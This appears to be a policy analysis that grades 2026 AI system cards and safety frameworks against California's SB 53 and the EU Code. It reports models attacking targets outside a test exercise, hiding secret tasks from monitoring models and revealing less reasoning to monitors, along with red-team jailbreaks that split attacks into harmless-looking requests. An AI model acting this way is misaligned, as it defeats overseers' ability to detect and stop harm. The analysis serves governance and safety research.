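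The decline in monitoring weakens the simulation as evidence, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' chains of thought, and Astra's reveal less than Sol's. If both models misbehaved equally often but the monitor was 47 percent as likely to notice Astra's misbehaviour, it would still produce 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol (34/73 ≈ 0.47). The card gives no detection rate for these tasks, so a reader can't work out how much of the improvement is real. The decoy test is stronger evidence on this point, because an attack is visible in what the model does.

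The outside testers' results also weaken the argument. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much it reasoned. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises with apparent internet access, and the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, this fell to 2 of 500. The institute could not tell how much any suspicion of being in a simulation influenced Astra's behaviour.

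A comparison with Sol also cannot establish that Astra's risk is acceptable. Astra misbehaves less often, but it is more capable and so can do more damage each time. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra broke through 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's internal systems, while Sol broke through 1. A full argument would have to weigh the lower frequency against the greater possible harm, or explain why the safeguards limit that harm. OpenAI did add a system that monitors the reasoning and actions of customers' agents in most of its products. The system can pause many of these agents, but OpenAI acknowledges that harm may occur before it does.

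OpenAI also wrote that it would not accept further declines in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It did not say what the limit was, so if the next model's reasoning were half as informative as Astra's, nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI had broken this commitment.

Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the alignment section, expanding its account of the tests' limitations and clarifying that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings. A change log at the top of the card gives the date of the revision, so readers who can find the original text can distinguish the later caveats from the reasons OpenAI gave at release.

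### The checklist applied to both releases

| Question | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rule and date | Shown for the definition of High; asserted for the test thresholds and the misalignment rule | Shown for the definition of Critical; absent for the standard its safeguards had to meet |
| 2. Results and elicitation | Shown for hacking; absent for the autonomy tests | Shown |
| 3. Link to risk | Shown for hacking; asserted for autonomy | Shown for hacking and biology; asserted for misalignment |
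| 4. Safety margin | Asserted: a precautionary High, with no measure of the caution | Shown for refusals; absent for later gains in ability |
| 5. Safeguards | Shown for misuse; asserted for misalignment | Shown |
| 6. Decision and advice | Asserted: names the committee and outside testers, but not what their findings changed | Asserted: also names OpenAI's leadership, with the same gap |
| 7. What would overturn it | Absent | Asserted: a limit on the decline in monitoring, with no figure |

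Some of these marks are debatable. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI lists remaining risks, such as undiscovered jailbreaks and criminals who pass its identity checks, which could count as an answer to question 7. But OpenAI expects some of these failures and does not say how many would make it withdraw or restrict the model.

Both cards go beyond boilerplate, and OpenAI published several results that count against its own decisions. The gaps are mostly at the end of the argument, where OpenAI has to explain why the remaining risk is low enough. The Astra card gives very detailed evidence, but readers have to trust OpenAI's judgment when it says it is confident.

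### OpenAI's documents for SB 53 and the EU Code

On 28 May 2026, between the two releases, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code. The document covers manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but notes that it includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

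This division could make a complaint like the Midas Project's harder to bring. In February, the critics could treat any breach of the Preparedness Framework as a breach of SB 53. OpenAI could now reply that some promises appear only in the Preparedness Framework and are voluntary. The promise to publish its reasoning for each major release might be one of them.

The two frameworks also use different definitions of harm. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A finding that a model poses little risk of severe harm in OpenAI's sense would therefore not show that it poses little catastrophic risk under SB 53.

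As a signatory of the EU Code, OpenAI also owed the AI Office a Model Report for each model. It does not appear to have published a summary of either report. Each model's system card contains a "public summary", but it summarizes the internal Safeguards Report that OpenAI prepares under its own framework.

The missing summaries may not breach the Code, because it does not require a summary in every case. OpenAI could also argue that its system cards serve as summaries, since they contain far more than the Code's minimum for one. But if OpenAI's Model Reports comply with the Code, the AI Office has answers that the public lacks to question 4, on the safety margin, and question 7, on what would overturn the conclusion.

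## Filings by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's documents are detailed enough for a reader to follow several decisions from threshold to conclusion. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes a safety framework and separate reports that test its models against that framework. Meta and xAI have different duties in the EU. This reference examines a 2026 filing from only one of these four companies, Anthropic, so it gives the other three no checklist marks.

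### Anthropic's documents

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, whose filters block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these filters in Mythos 5.1, which is available only to people and organisations Anthropic has vetted.

The rules for both versions come from the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that no other major AI company had yet explained in detail how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic uses the same framework for the EU Code. The framework shares its thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research with Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic misapplied one of these thresholds, it would breach both its own policy and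 the framework that binds it in California.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models is more than 200 pages long. It presumably serves as the transparency report under SB 53, since its introduction includes several of the basic items the law requires, such as a contact page, the kinds of output and the restrictions on use.

Part of Anthropic's argument is in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which assesses all the company's models as of 15 July. The card describes how the new model changes that assessment. For example, Anthropic writes in the card that its safeguards keep the catastrophic risk from known biological and chemical weapons "low, but still not negligible", and refers readers to the Risk Report for the reasons. The card's executive summary gives a separate conclusion for each risk but none for the release as a whole.

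### Biological weapons

Anthropic has two capability tiers for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

Three automated tests bear on CB-1. Before giving the results, Anthropic states what score it would consider notable on each.

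| Test | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to obtain a virus, first task | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Planning how to obtain a virus, second task | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | All 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test because it doubts that the designs that pass would work biologically. It concludes from the results as a whole that the model may have reached CB-1, and treats the model as though it had. The exact scores matter little here because the CB-1 safeguards are already in place. Anthropic gives having safeguards in place as a reason for sometimes spending less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

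The decision on CB-2 was harder. One test used a task that Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given to 57 people from the top of the field's US job market. They predicted how well RNA sequences performed an undisclosed function, then designed better ones. On the prediction part, Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th percentile of participants, and one of its eight attempts beat all of them. It also passed Anthropic's benchmark for predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly.

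Anthropic considers such results necessary but not sufficient for CB-2, so it also asked experts to plan attacks with the model's help and to rate that help from 0 to 4. A 4 means the model provided rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could provide. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

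Another exercise produced evidence pointing towards CB-2. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting crops against an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included experts in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the others, and the best team without such experts beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

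Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario. CB-2 is about replacing scarce experts, and the model had arguably begun to do that. But five teams are a small sample, the task was defensive, and a specialist with a doctorate is not necessarily one of the few world-leading experts the definition refers to.

Anthropic bases its conclusion on four weaknesses:

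- the model rarely produces ideas that reviewers consider new;
- it accepts a user's framing and makes overly optimistic plans;
- it sometimes misrepresents what published studies found;
- it gives unhedged estimates and plans that ignore practical limits.

These are specific enough for an outside biologist to dispute. However, the experts mostly worked with an earlier, helpful-only version of the model, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses are somewhat worse in that version than in the one it released. If so, the exercise understated the released model's abilities on the points that kept it out of CB-2. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence. It also gave the model wider biological safeguards than it gave weaker models, which provides some protection if the conclusion is wrong.

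### The missing number

Anthropic writes, "We therefore conclude that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold". On its own, this sentence fails the substitution test because it would read the same for another model with different scores. The four weaknesses make the conclusion more informative, but Anthropic does not explain how much a model would have to improve on them to cross the threshold.

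Anthropic next released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In a similar exercise, graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic again concluded that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that conclusion but objected that readers need to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", mostly with good results. Siméon Campos had used the same word to describe companies' justifications more than a year earlier.

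Anthropic could use its existing scale to set a rule, for example by committing to treat a model as CB-2 once half of its experts gave the model a 4. People could then check whether Anthropic had followed the rule, even if they thought it too strict or too lax.

The August Risk Report lists changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy since the previous report, including updated thresholds for new biological weapons and automated AI research. Readers therefore need to know when Anthropic set the thresholds, and they have to compare two versions of the policy to tell whether Mythos 5.1 would have passed under the old wording.

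### Hacking

The Frontier Compliance Framework has two tiers for cyberattacks. In Tier 1, a model gives meaningful help with known techniques but still depends on people to complete a large operation. In Tier 2, it can run an entire operation by itself, develop new methods of attack, and adapt to keep its access to a system.

Anthropic describes four tests of Mythos 5.1 with its filters off. Three of them produced very different results, mostly because the model received different amounts of help in each.

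| Test | What the model starts with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Known crashes, with the browser's sandbox removed | Working attack in 245 of 250 attempts (98%) |
| ExploitBench | Known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Full control in 222 of 410 attempts (54%) |
| OSS-Fuzz | A place to begin, with no clues about flaws | Top score on 17 of about 830 targets (2%) |

A sandbox is a barrier that limits the damage a compromised program can do. On OSS-Fuzz, the previous model, Mythos 5, had earned the top score 13 times. In the fourth test, ExploitGym, the new model also did better than Mythos 5 at turning known flaws into attacks.

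Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 is in Tier 1 but "getting closer to Tier 2", and says it has not yet seen novel offensive capability from the model. The evidence only partly supports these conclusions. None of the four tests requires the model to attack a whole network or to keep its access after defenders respond, so they cover only some of the skills that define Tier 2. Anthropic also doesn't explain what would count as novel. A critic could cite, as evidence of novel capability, the 17 targets on which the model took control of a program without any clues about its flaws.

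OpenAI's conclusion about Astra shows how much the choice of test matters. OpenAI placed Astra in its highest tier partly because the model had broken into the official release of a web browser. Anthropic's Firefox test had no sandbox, so Mythos 5.1's score of 98 percent does not show whether it could do the same. Readers cannot tell from the two cards which company was stricter.

### Why Anthropic considers Fable 5.1 safe to sell

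Anthropic's argument for giving the public access to a model with these skills has three steps:

1. Filters screen all of Fable 5.1's traffic. In most products, they pass flagged requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.
2. The filters triggered consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability.
3. Fable 5.1 therefore gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

A reader can reconstruct this reasoning. If the filters had missed half of the test requests, the conclusion would have been false. But the requests in the second step were not disguised, so the argument also needs evidence that the filters work against people trying to get around them.

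Anthropic hired outside firms to provide it. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in about 74 hours of testing and more than 6,500 requests. It reported 11 possible breaks, one of which Anthropic judged to be permitted use. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into small requests that looked harmless, without revealing the goal. Four of the ten ended in a working attack, each time with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps.

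Anthropic expects that weaker models would have done about as well alone. If so, the four attacks reveal little about Fable 5.1. But Anthropic does not report a run in which the weaker model tried the same tasks without help. Such a run would take few resources and would show how much Fable 5.1 had contributed.

Two other firms had less success. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers to 2 of 200 harmful or ambiguous questions. In a separate set of 24 scenarios, it found flaws in code, which Anthropic permits, but produced no working attacks.

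Anthropic writes that it chose "a wider safety margin" because the model's hacking skills had increased. Anthropic uses the phrase to mean that its filters also block some harmless requests, which is different from the safety margin in the EU Code. A strict filter can help offset the errors that the Code's margin is meant to cover, but Anthropic gives no figure for how much extra risk the filter should cover.

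This evidence also applies only to Fable 5.1. Customers who use Mythos 5.1 with relaxed filters pose a different risk, and the main safeguard against it is vetting. Anthropic's card names its vetting programmes, but the sections on biology and hacking do not report any test of how well those programmes screen applicants.

### Automated AI research

Anthropic also assesses whether its models could automate AI research, which might make progress too fast for anyone to oversee. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

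Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 meets neither condition. Its main reason is that staff used the model extensively before release, and it "does not seem close" to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The card lists the kinds of mistakes staff saw, such as stating guesses as facts and ignoring key instructions, but quotes no examples. Anthropic gave the same main reason for earlier models.

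Some of the other evidence is easier to assess. In the CoBench test, a model receives Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic believes a model able to replace its staff would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. On Anthropic's index of general ability, Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 and its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, scored 160.73, a difference well within the margin of error.

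Anthropic also published several pages of findings from the non-profit METR. METR had ten business days of access, received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It also saw signs of faster-than-expected progress in some of the relevant skills. METR stated that its work was not meant to verify whether the model crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds, so its findings support Anthropic's conclusion but do not confirm it.

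Outsiders can't check the second condition, because Anthropic considers many of its measures of research speed sensitive and removed them from the public Risk Report. SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify redactions in the documents they publish under it. Anthropic could argue that this rule does not cover its risk reports, which it publishes under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Even so, the threshold's number was useful because it let a critic and the company argue about the same figure, which was not possible with CB-2. Shortly before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz argued partly on this basis that Anthropic should have treated the model as having reached the threshold. Anthropic could reply that 1.9 is still below the threshold of 2.

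### Misalignment and manipulation

Anthropic handled doubt differently in two other areas. In August, after disclosing incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had become less certain, so it in effect added a rough safety margin of one level.

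Anthropic kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.1, although the model was better than earlier ones at hiding what it did. In a test called LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a secret task without alerting a second model that monitors it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9 percent with it. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, had succeeded 15 percent of the time in both settings, against the weaker monitor that Anthropic used then.

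Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 is not significantly better at undermining its current oversight than Mythos Preview was at undermining the oversight in place at its release. Readers can follow the reasoning and disagree with it. The stronger monitor offset the model's greater skill in only one of two settings, so the conclusion depends heavily on how often staff use the model without extended reasoning, which the card's update on misalignment risk doesn't report.

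In simulated influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2 for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" and did not resolve the doubt in favour of caution. It explained that models now score near the top of this test, so the test no longer distinguishes well between them, and that the targets were simulated people.

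Both objections are reasonable grounds for distrusting the test, but a company could have raised them before seeing the score. In biology, Anthropic could not tell whether the model had reached CB-1, so it assumed that it had. The EU Code requires the safety margin to account for weaknesses in the assessment, whereas a company that discounts a worrying result because its test is weak uses that weakness as a reason for less caution.

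### The UK institute and Mythos 5.1

In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Kelly (2026) notes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that similar organisations in the United States did have access.

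Anthropic had written at launch that the model was available only to some American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to expand access. The statement gave no reason for the restriction. The British government did not criticise Anthropic. The Cabinet Office said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other developers.

A possible explanation emerged later that month, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two more GPT-6 models. Citing Politico, Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) adds that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were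 secure first.

An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". If so, it may also have applied to Mythos 5.1. But the institute tested OpenAI's Astra the same week Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, so the policy either allowed exceptions or required only that American testers go first.

The White House soon dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again give the institute early access. Mowshowitz's review shows that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, published in November, has a section on the institute's tests.

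The institute's absence mattered because it has a record of finding problems. It had developed a jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex in only about ten hours. The Mythos 5.1 card's sections on weapons, AI research and hacking credit many outside testers but do not mention the institute, so a reader of them would not know that a regular tester was missing.

Neither law clearly required Anthropic to point this out. SB 53 requires a summary of the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which does not naturally include evaluators who did not. The EU Code requires a company to give a justification only if no independent evaluators took part. A company can therefore change its testers from one release to the next without telling the public, and each filing may still look complete.

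### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's model cards summarise the test results, and its separate safety reports contain the full results and the plans for reducing risk, according to the company's website. Someone checking a release therefore needs the safety report.

The tests follow Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026, and the website lists the dates of the three earlier versions. Readers can use these dates to work out which rules were in force when a model came out, which helps with question 1 of the checklist.

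One of the two main changes in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is the addition of "Tracked Capability Levels". These sit below the existing "Critical Capability Levels" and trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards while a risk is significant but not yet critical. This earlier stage can partly serve as a safety margin. If a test slightly understates a model's abilities, the company may still have some safeguards in place before the model reaches the critical level.

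The other change raised the security standard for risks of misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than governments. Anthropic had lowered its standard for protection against insiders before it released Claude Opus 4.

Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro shows the earlier form of its safety reports. It came out before version 3.1 and before SB 53 took effect, so it does not show how Google complies with California's law. It addresses question 3, on how test results relate to real harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind looked for scenarios in which the model could plausibly help an attacker cause severe harm. It drew on published research, past cases, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement.

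Google DeepMind warns that its estimates of harm are "highly uncertain" because there is so little data, and it uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve the most attention. An estimate can be good enough for that purpose but too uncertain to justify a release. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people by somewhere between 0.001 and 0.1 percentage points. The expected harm is then between 0.1 and 10 deaths a year (10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1; 10,000 × 0.001 = 10). A company could rank this above a scenario with an expected harm of 0.01 deaths a year. But if its limit were 1 death a year, it could not tell from the range whether the model met it.

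### Meta and xAI

Meta has not signed the Code, so it could comply with both the AI Act and SB 53 without writing the kind of justification the Code requires, although the Commission could ask for more.

xAI is in almost the reverse position. It signed only the chapter that contains the duty to justify, so it owes the AI Office a full Model Report for each model in the systemic-risk class, though the public may see little of that reasoning. California's law treats the two companies alike if both are large frontier developers.

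### The checklist applied to Anthropic's card

The marks below cover three of the risks in the card. They exclude misalignment because most of Anthropic's argument about it is in the Risk Report.

| Question | Biological weapons | Hacking | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rule and date | Shown for the definition; absent for a deciding score | Shown for the definition; absent for a deciding score | Shown for the definition, with a twofold acceleration as the measure |
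| 2. Results and elicitation | Shown | Shown | Shown for the model's abilities; absent for research speed |
| 3. Link to risk | Shown | Asserted for Tier 1; shown for the public version | Asserted: mainly the experience of staff |
| 4. Safety margin | Asserted: extra safeguards, with no measure of the caution | Asserted: "wider", with no figure | Absent |
| 5. Safeguards | Asserted: a list, with the reasons in the Risk Report | Shown for the filters; asserted for the vetting | Not needed if the conclusion is right |
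| 6. Decision and advice | Asserted: outside experts, but no named decision-maker | Asserted: outside testers, but no named decision-maker | Shown for METR's advice; absent for who decided |
| 7. What would overturn it | Asserted: fewer weaknesses, with no measure | Asserted: "novel" capability, with no definition | Shown: a sustained doubling of research speed |

The mark for question 3 in biology is generous. Anthropic gives detailed reasons for its conclusion on CB-2, but the crop disease exercise partly contradicts them. Another reader might want Anthropic to address this more fully before accepting that the link has been shown.

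Anthropic answers question 4 least well, since it never gives the size of a safety margin. Its next weakest answer is to question 6. Anthropic writes that outside evaluators' findings contribute to its decisions about launching a model, but its account of the assessment process does not name the person or committee that decided, or describe anything that the findings changed. OpenAI named its committee but also did not describe anything that outside advice changed. On question 7, both companies usually describe what would worry them without giving a level at which they would act.

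## Whether the duties changed what companies write

Crediting the two laws with the long system cards of 2026 requires evidence that companies explain their releases more fully than before and that the laws caused the change. A company might also explain more because its models have become more dangerous, or because it had already promised to in a voluntary framework.

The duties may change little of what the public sees, because neither the EU Code nor SB 53 expressly requires companies to publish their reasons for releasing a model. A company could comply with both without adding any justification to its system cards.

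### Frameworks before SB 53

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline from the month before SB 53 took effect. The team, from SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent.

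The frameworks were especially weak on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, where every company scored below 25 percent. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company's choice of safeguards implies a risk tolerance even if the company never states one, but outsiders can't easily examine a tolerance that is only implied. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often didn't make clear who had the final say.

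Better frameworks were possible at the time, since a company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54 percent. The gap between the best practices and the median was widest for governance (75 percent against 20) and narrowest for analysing and evaluating risk (39 against 17). Companies can copy governance practices from other industries, but some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet.

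These scores measure what companies promised, not how they explained particular releases, and a company with a vague framework could still write a good system card. The EU duties had already applied since August, so the study is a better baseline for California's law than for the EU's.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), a broader survey, found that companies were becoming less open. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their training data, computing power and usage policies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and a different set of companies, but Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, which the index also covered in 2024, all lost points.

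Signatories of the EU Code scored slightly higher than other companies, but this is weak evidence that the Code improved their reasoning. The difference came mostly from information about how people may use the models, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. Scoring had also finished by October 2025, at most two months after the EU duties began.

The index is also a crude measure of release decisions. In its 2023 and 2024 editions, only one of the 100 indicators covered how a developer decides to release a model. The 2025 edition's findings on testing are more relevant. Companies usually published test results, but with too little detail about their methods for outsiders to reproduce them.

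### Fuller frameworks in 2026

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published new or fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) links these updates to the approaching American and European deadlines. It adds that the frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", independent audits and clear decision authority.

Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the index, using evidence collected up to 3 June. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. xAI received a D, and Mistral and DeepSeek failed.

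The overall rankings do not fit the idea that signing the Code makes a company more open. Meta, which has not signed, rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because it described its risks and threat models in more detail. xAI signed the safety chapter and fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral signed the whole Code and came last, and the index recommends that it publish a full safety framework.

California's law could explain some of this, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks whether or not they have signed the EU Code. Mistral may be too small to count as a large developer. But three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the overall grades also cover matters such as military contracts and the treatment of whistleblowers.

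The index can show that frameworks have become fuller, but not whether a reader could retrace a particular release decision. Its criticisms do match gaps in the filings. For example, the Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. A reader trying to find out who approved a Google DeepMind model, and who could have stopped it, would have the same difficulty.

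### Changes that companies did not announce

To check a release, a reader needs to know which rule was in force at the time. This is harder to work out if the company changes its framework without saying what changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often this happens.

Zhu collected every available public version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for instance, a threshold, the strength of a promise or the consequence of a test result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would learn of the change. The eight revisions that came with such an account contained 392 material changes.

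| What the company's account revealed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or its type, but not how it changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing specific | 118 | 30% |

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it added a footnote under which a model derived from one below the High tier, for example by fine-tuning, would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the footnote. Someone who relied on the changelog could later have wondered why OpenAI had released such a model without new safeguards.

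Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. When describing their changes, companies did not state the change and its direction for 70 percent of weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of strengthened ones. They left out the change entirely at similar rates, 33 percent for weakened commitments and 30 percent for strengthened ones. Companies therefore tended to describe weakened commitments in general terms rather than conceal them altogether.

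The exact percentages are uncertain. An AI model did the first round of classification and Zhu settled the disputed cases, but no other person classified the changes independently. When two other AI models classified a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, but their overall rates differed from Zhu's by only a few percentage points.

SB 53's duty to justify changes to a framework did not visibly make companies clearer about what they changed. Companies failed to state clearly 60 percent of the material changes in the three revisions from before 2026, and 67 percent in the five later ones. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups, so the comparison does not show that the law made disclosure worse. It does suggest a weakness in the duty, because a company can explain why it revised its framework without listing what it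 changed.

Zhu proposes that companies should have to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of some revisions. In one that Zhu checked, the markup showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written accounts did not convey two of them. Anthropic did not publish a markup for its largest revision, which contained 86 material changes.

Some companies gave readers even less information. Zhu found no account of any of xAI's four revisions, including one in June 2026 with 44 material changes. If xAI is a large developer and that revision was material under SB 53, the law required xAI to publish a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published a changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses for both laws, but withdrew the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the changelog against the old text.

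### Two OpenAI cards compared

Comparing two cards for similar products is a more direct way to look for changes in release reasoning. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) in November 2025, about six weeks before SB 53 took effect, and the card for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Both models write software, and OpenAI treated both as High in biology. The EU duties already applied in November, so the comparison can reveal only an effect of SB 53.

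| Content | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model for cyberattacks | No | Yes |
| Summary of the internal report on cyber safeguards | No | Yes |
| Why the remaining cyber risk is acceptable | No | Yes |
| Risks from OpenAI's own use of a misaligned model | No | Yes |
| METR's tests of autonomy | Yes | No |
| The Safety Advisory Group's further recommendations | Yes | No |
| Tests of malware refusals and prompt injection (hidden malicious instructions) | Yes | No |
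| Definition of High in cybersecurity | Yes | Same wording |
| Three skills behind severe attacks, and the limits of the tests | Yes | Nearly the same wording |
| Scores that count as High on the hacking tests | No | No |

The new material includes the company's reasons for accepting a risk, but this is weaker evidence for an effect of SB 53 than it seems, because the November card also gave reasons for its main conclusion, that the model was not High in cybersecurity. OpenAI explained there that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made occasional mistakes on CVE-Bench, which tests the ability to exploit flaws in web applications, and that a pattern of mistakes would rule out large-scale attacks.

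OpenAI also reported the security firm Irregular's conclusion that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. In February, OpenAI published the new model's success rates in Irregular's tests but no similar conclusion about what they meant. Readers therefore gained OpenAI's own reasoning about the risk but got less of Irregular's than before.

The loss of METR's section matters more. In November, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 2 hours 42 minutes, and thought models were unlikely to reach 20 hours within six months. Less than three months later, OpenAI decided that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need certain safeguards because there was no evidence of long-range autonomy. An updated METR estimate would have been useful evidence, but the February card contains neither an estimate nor an explanation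 of why METR's section was gone.

The card also gives less detail about OpenAI's internal advice. In November, OpenAI disclosed that its Safety Advisory Group had recommended harder hacking tests, faster investment in safeguards and better elicitation by outside testers. In February, it reported that the group found the safeguards sufficient, but not what else the group had recommended.

### The July 2025 template

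SB 53 was not needed to produce the new sections, because OpenAI had written very similar ones before either law's duties applied. In July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users. This was OpenAI's first release with High capability in biology. The card for ChatGPT agent already contained a threat model, a summary of the internal Safeguards Report and a section on why the remaining risk was acceptable. The final EU Code had been published a week earlier, and Article 55 would not apply for another two weeks.

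OpenAI reused some of the wording in its February card for GPT-5.3-Codex. In both cards, it considers the risk from undiscovered jailbreaks "sufficiently minimized primarily because discovering such jailbreaks will be challenging". The February card's security section even refers to protecting the model weights "used to power ChatGPT agent".

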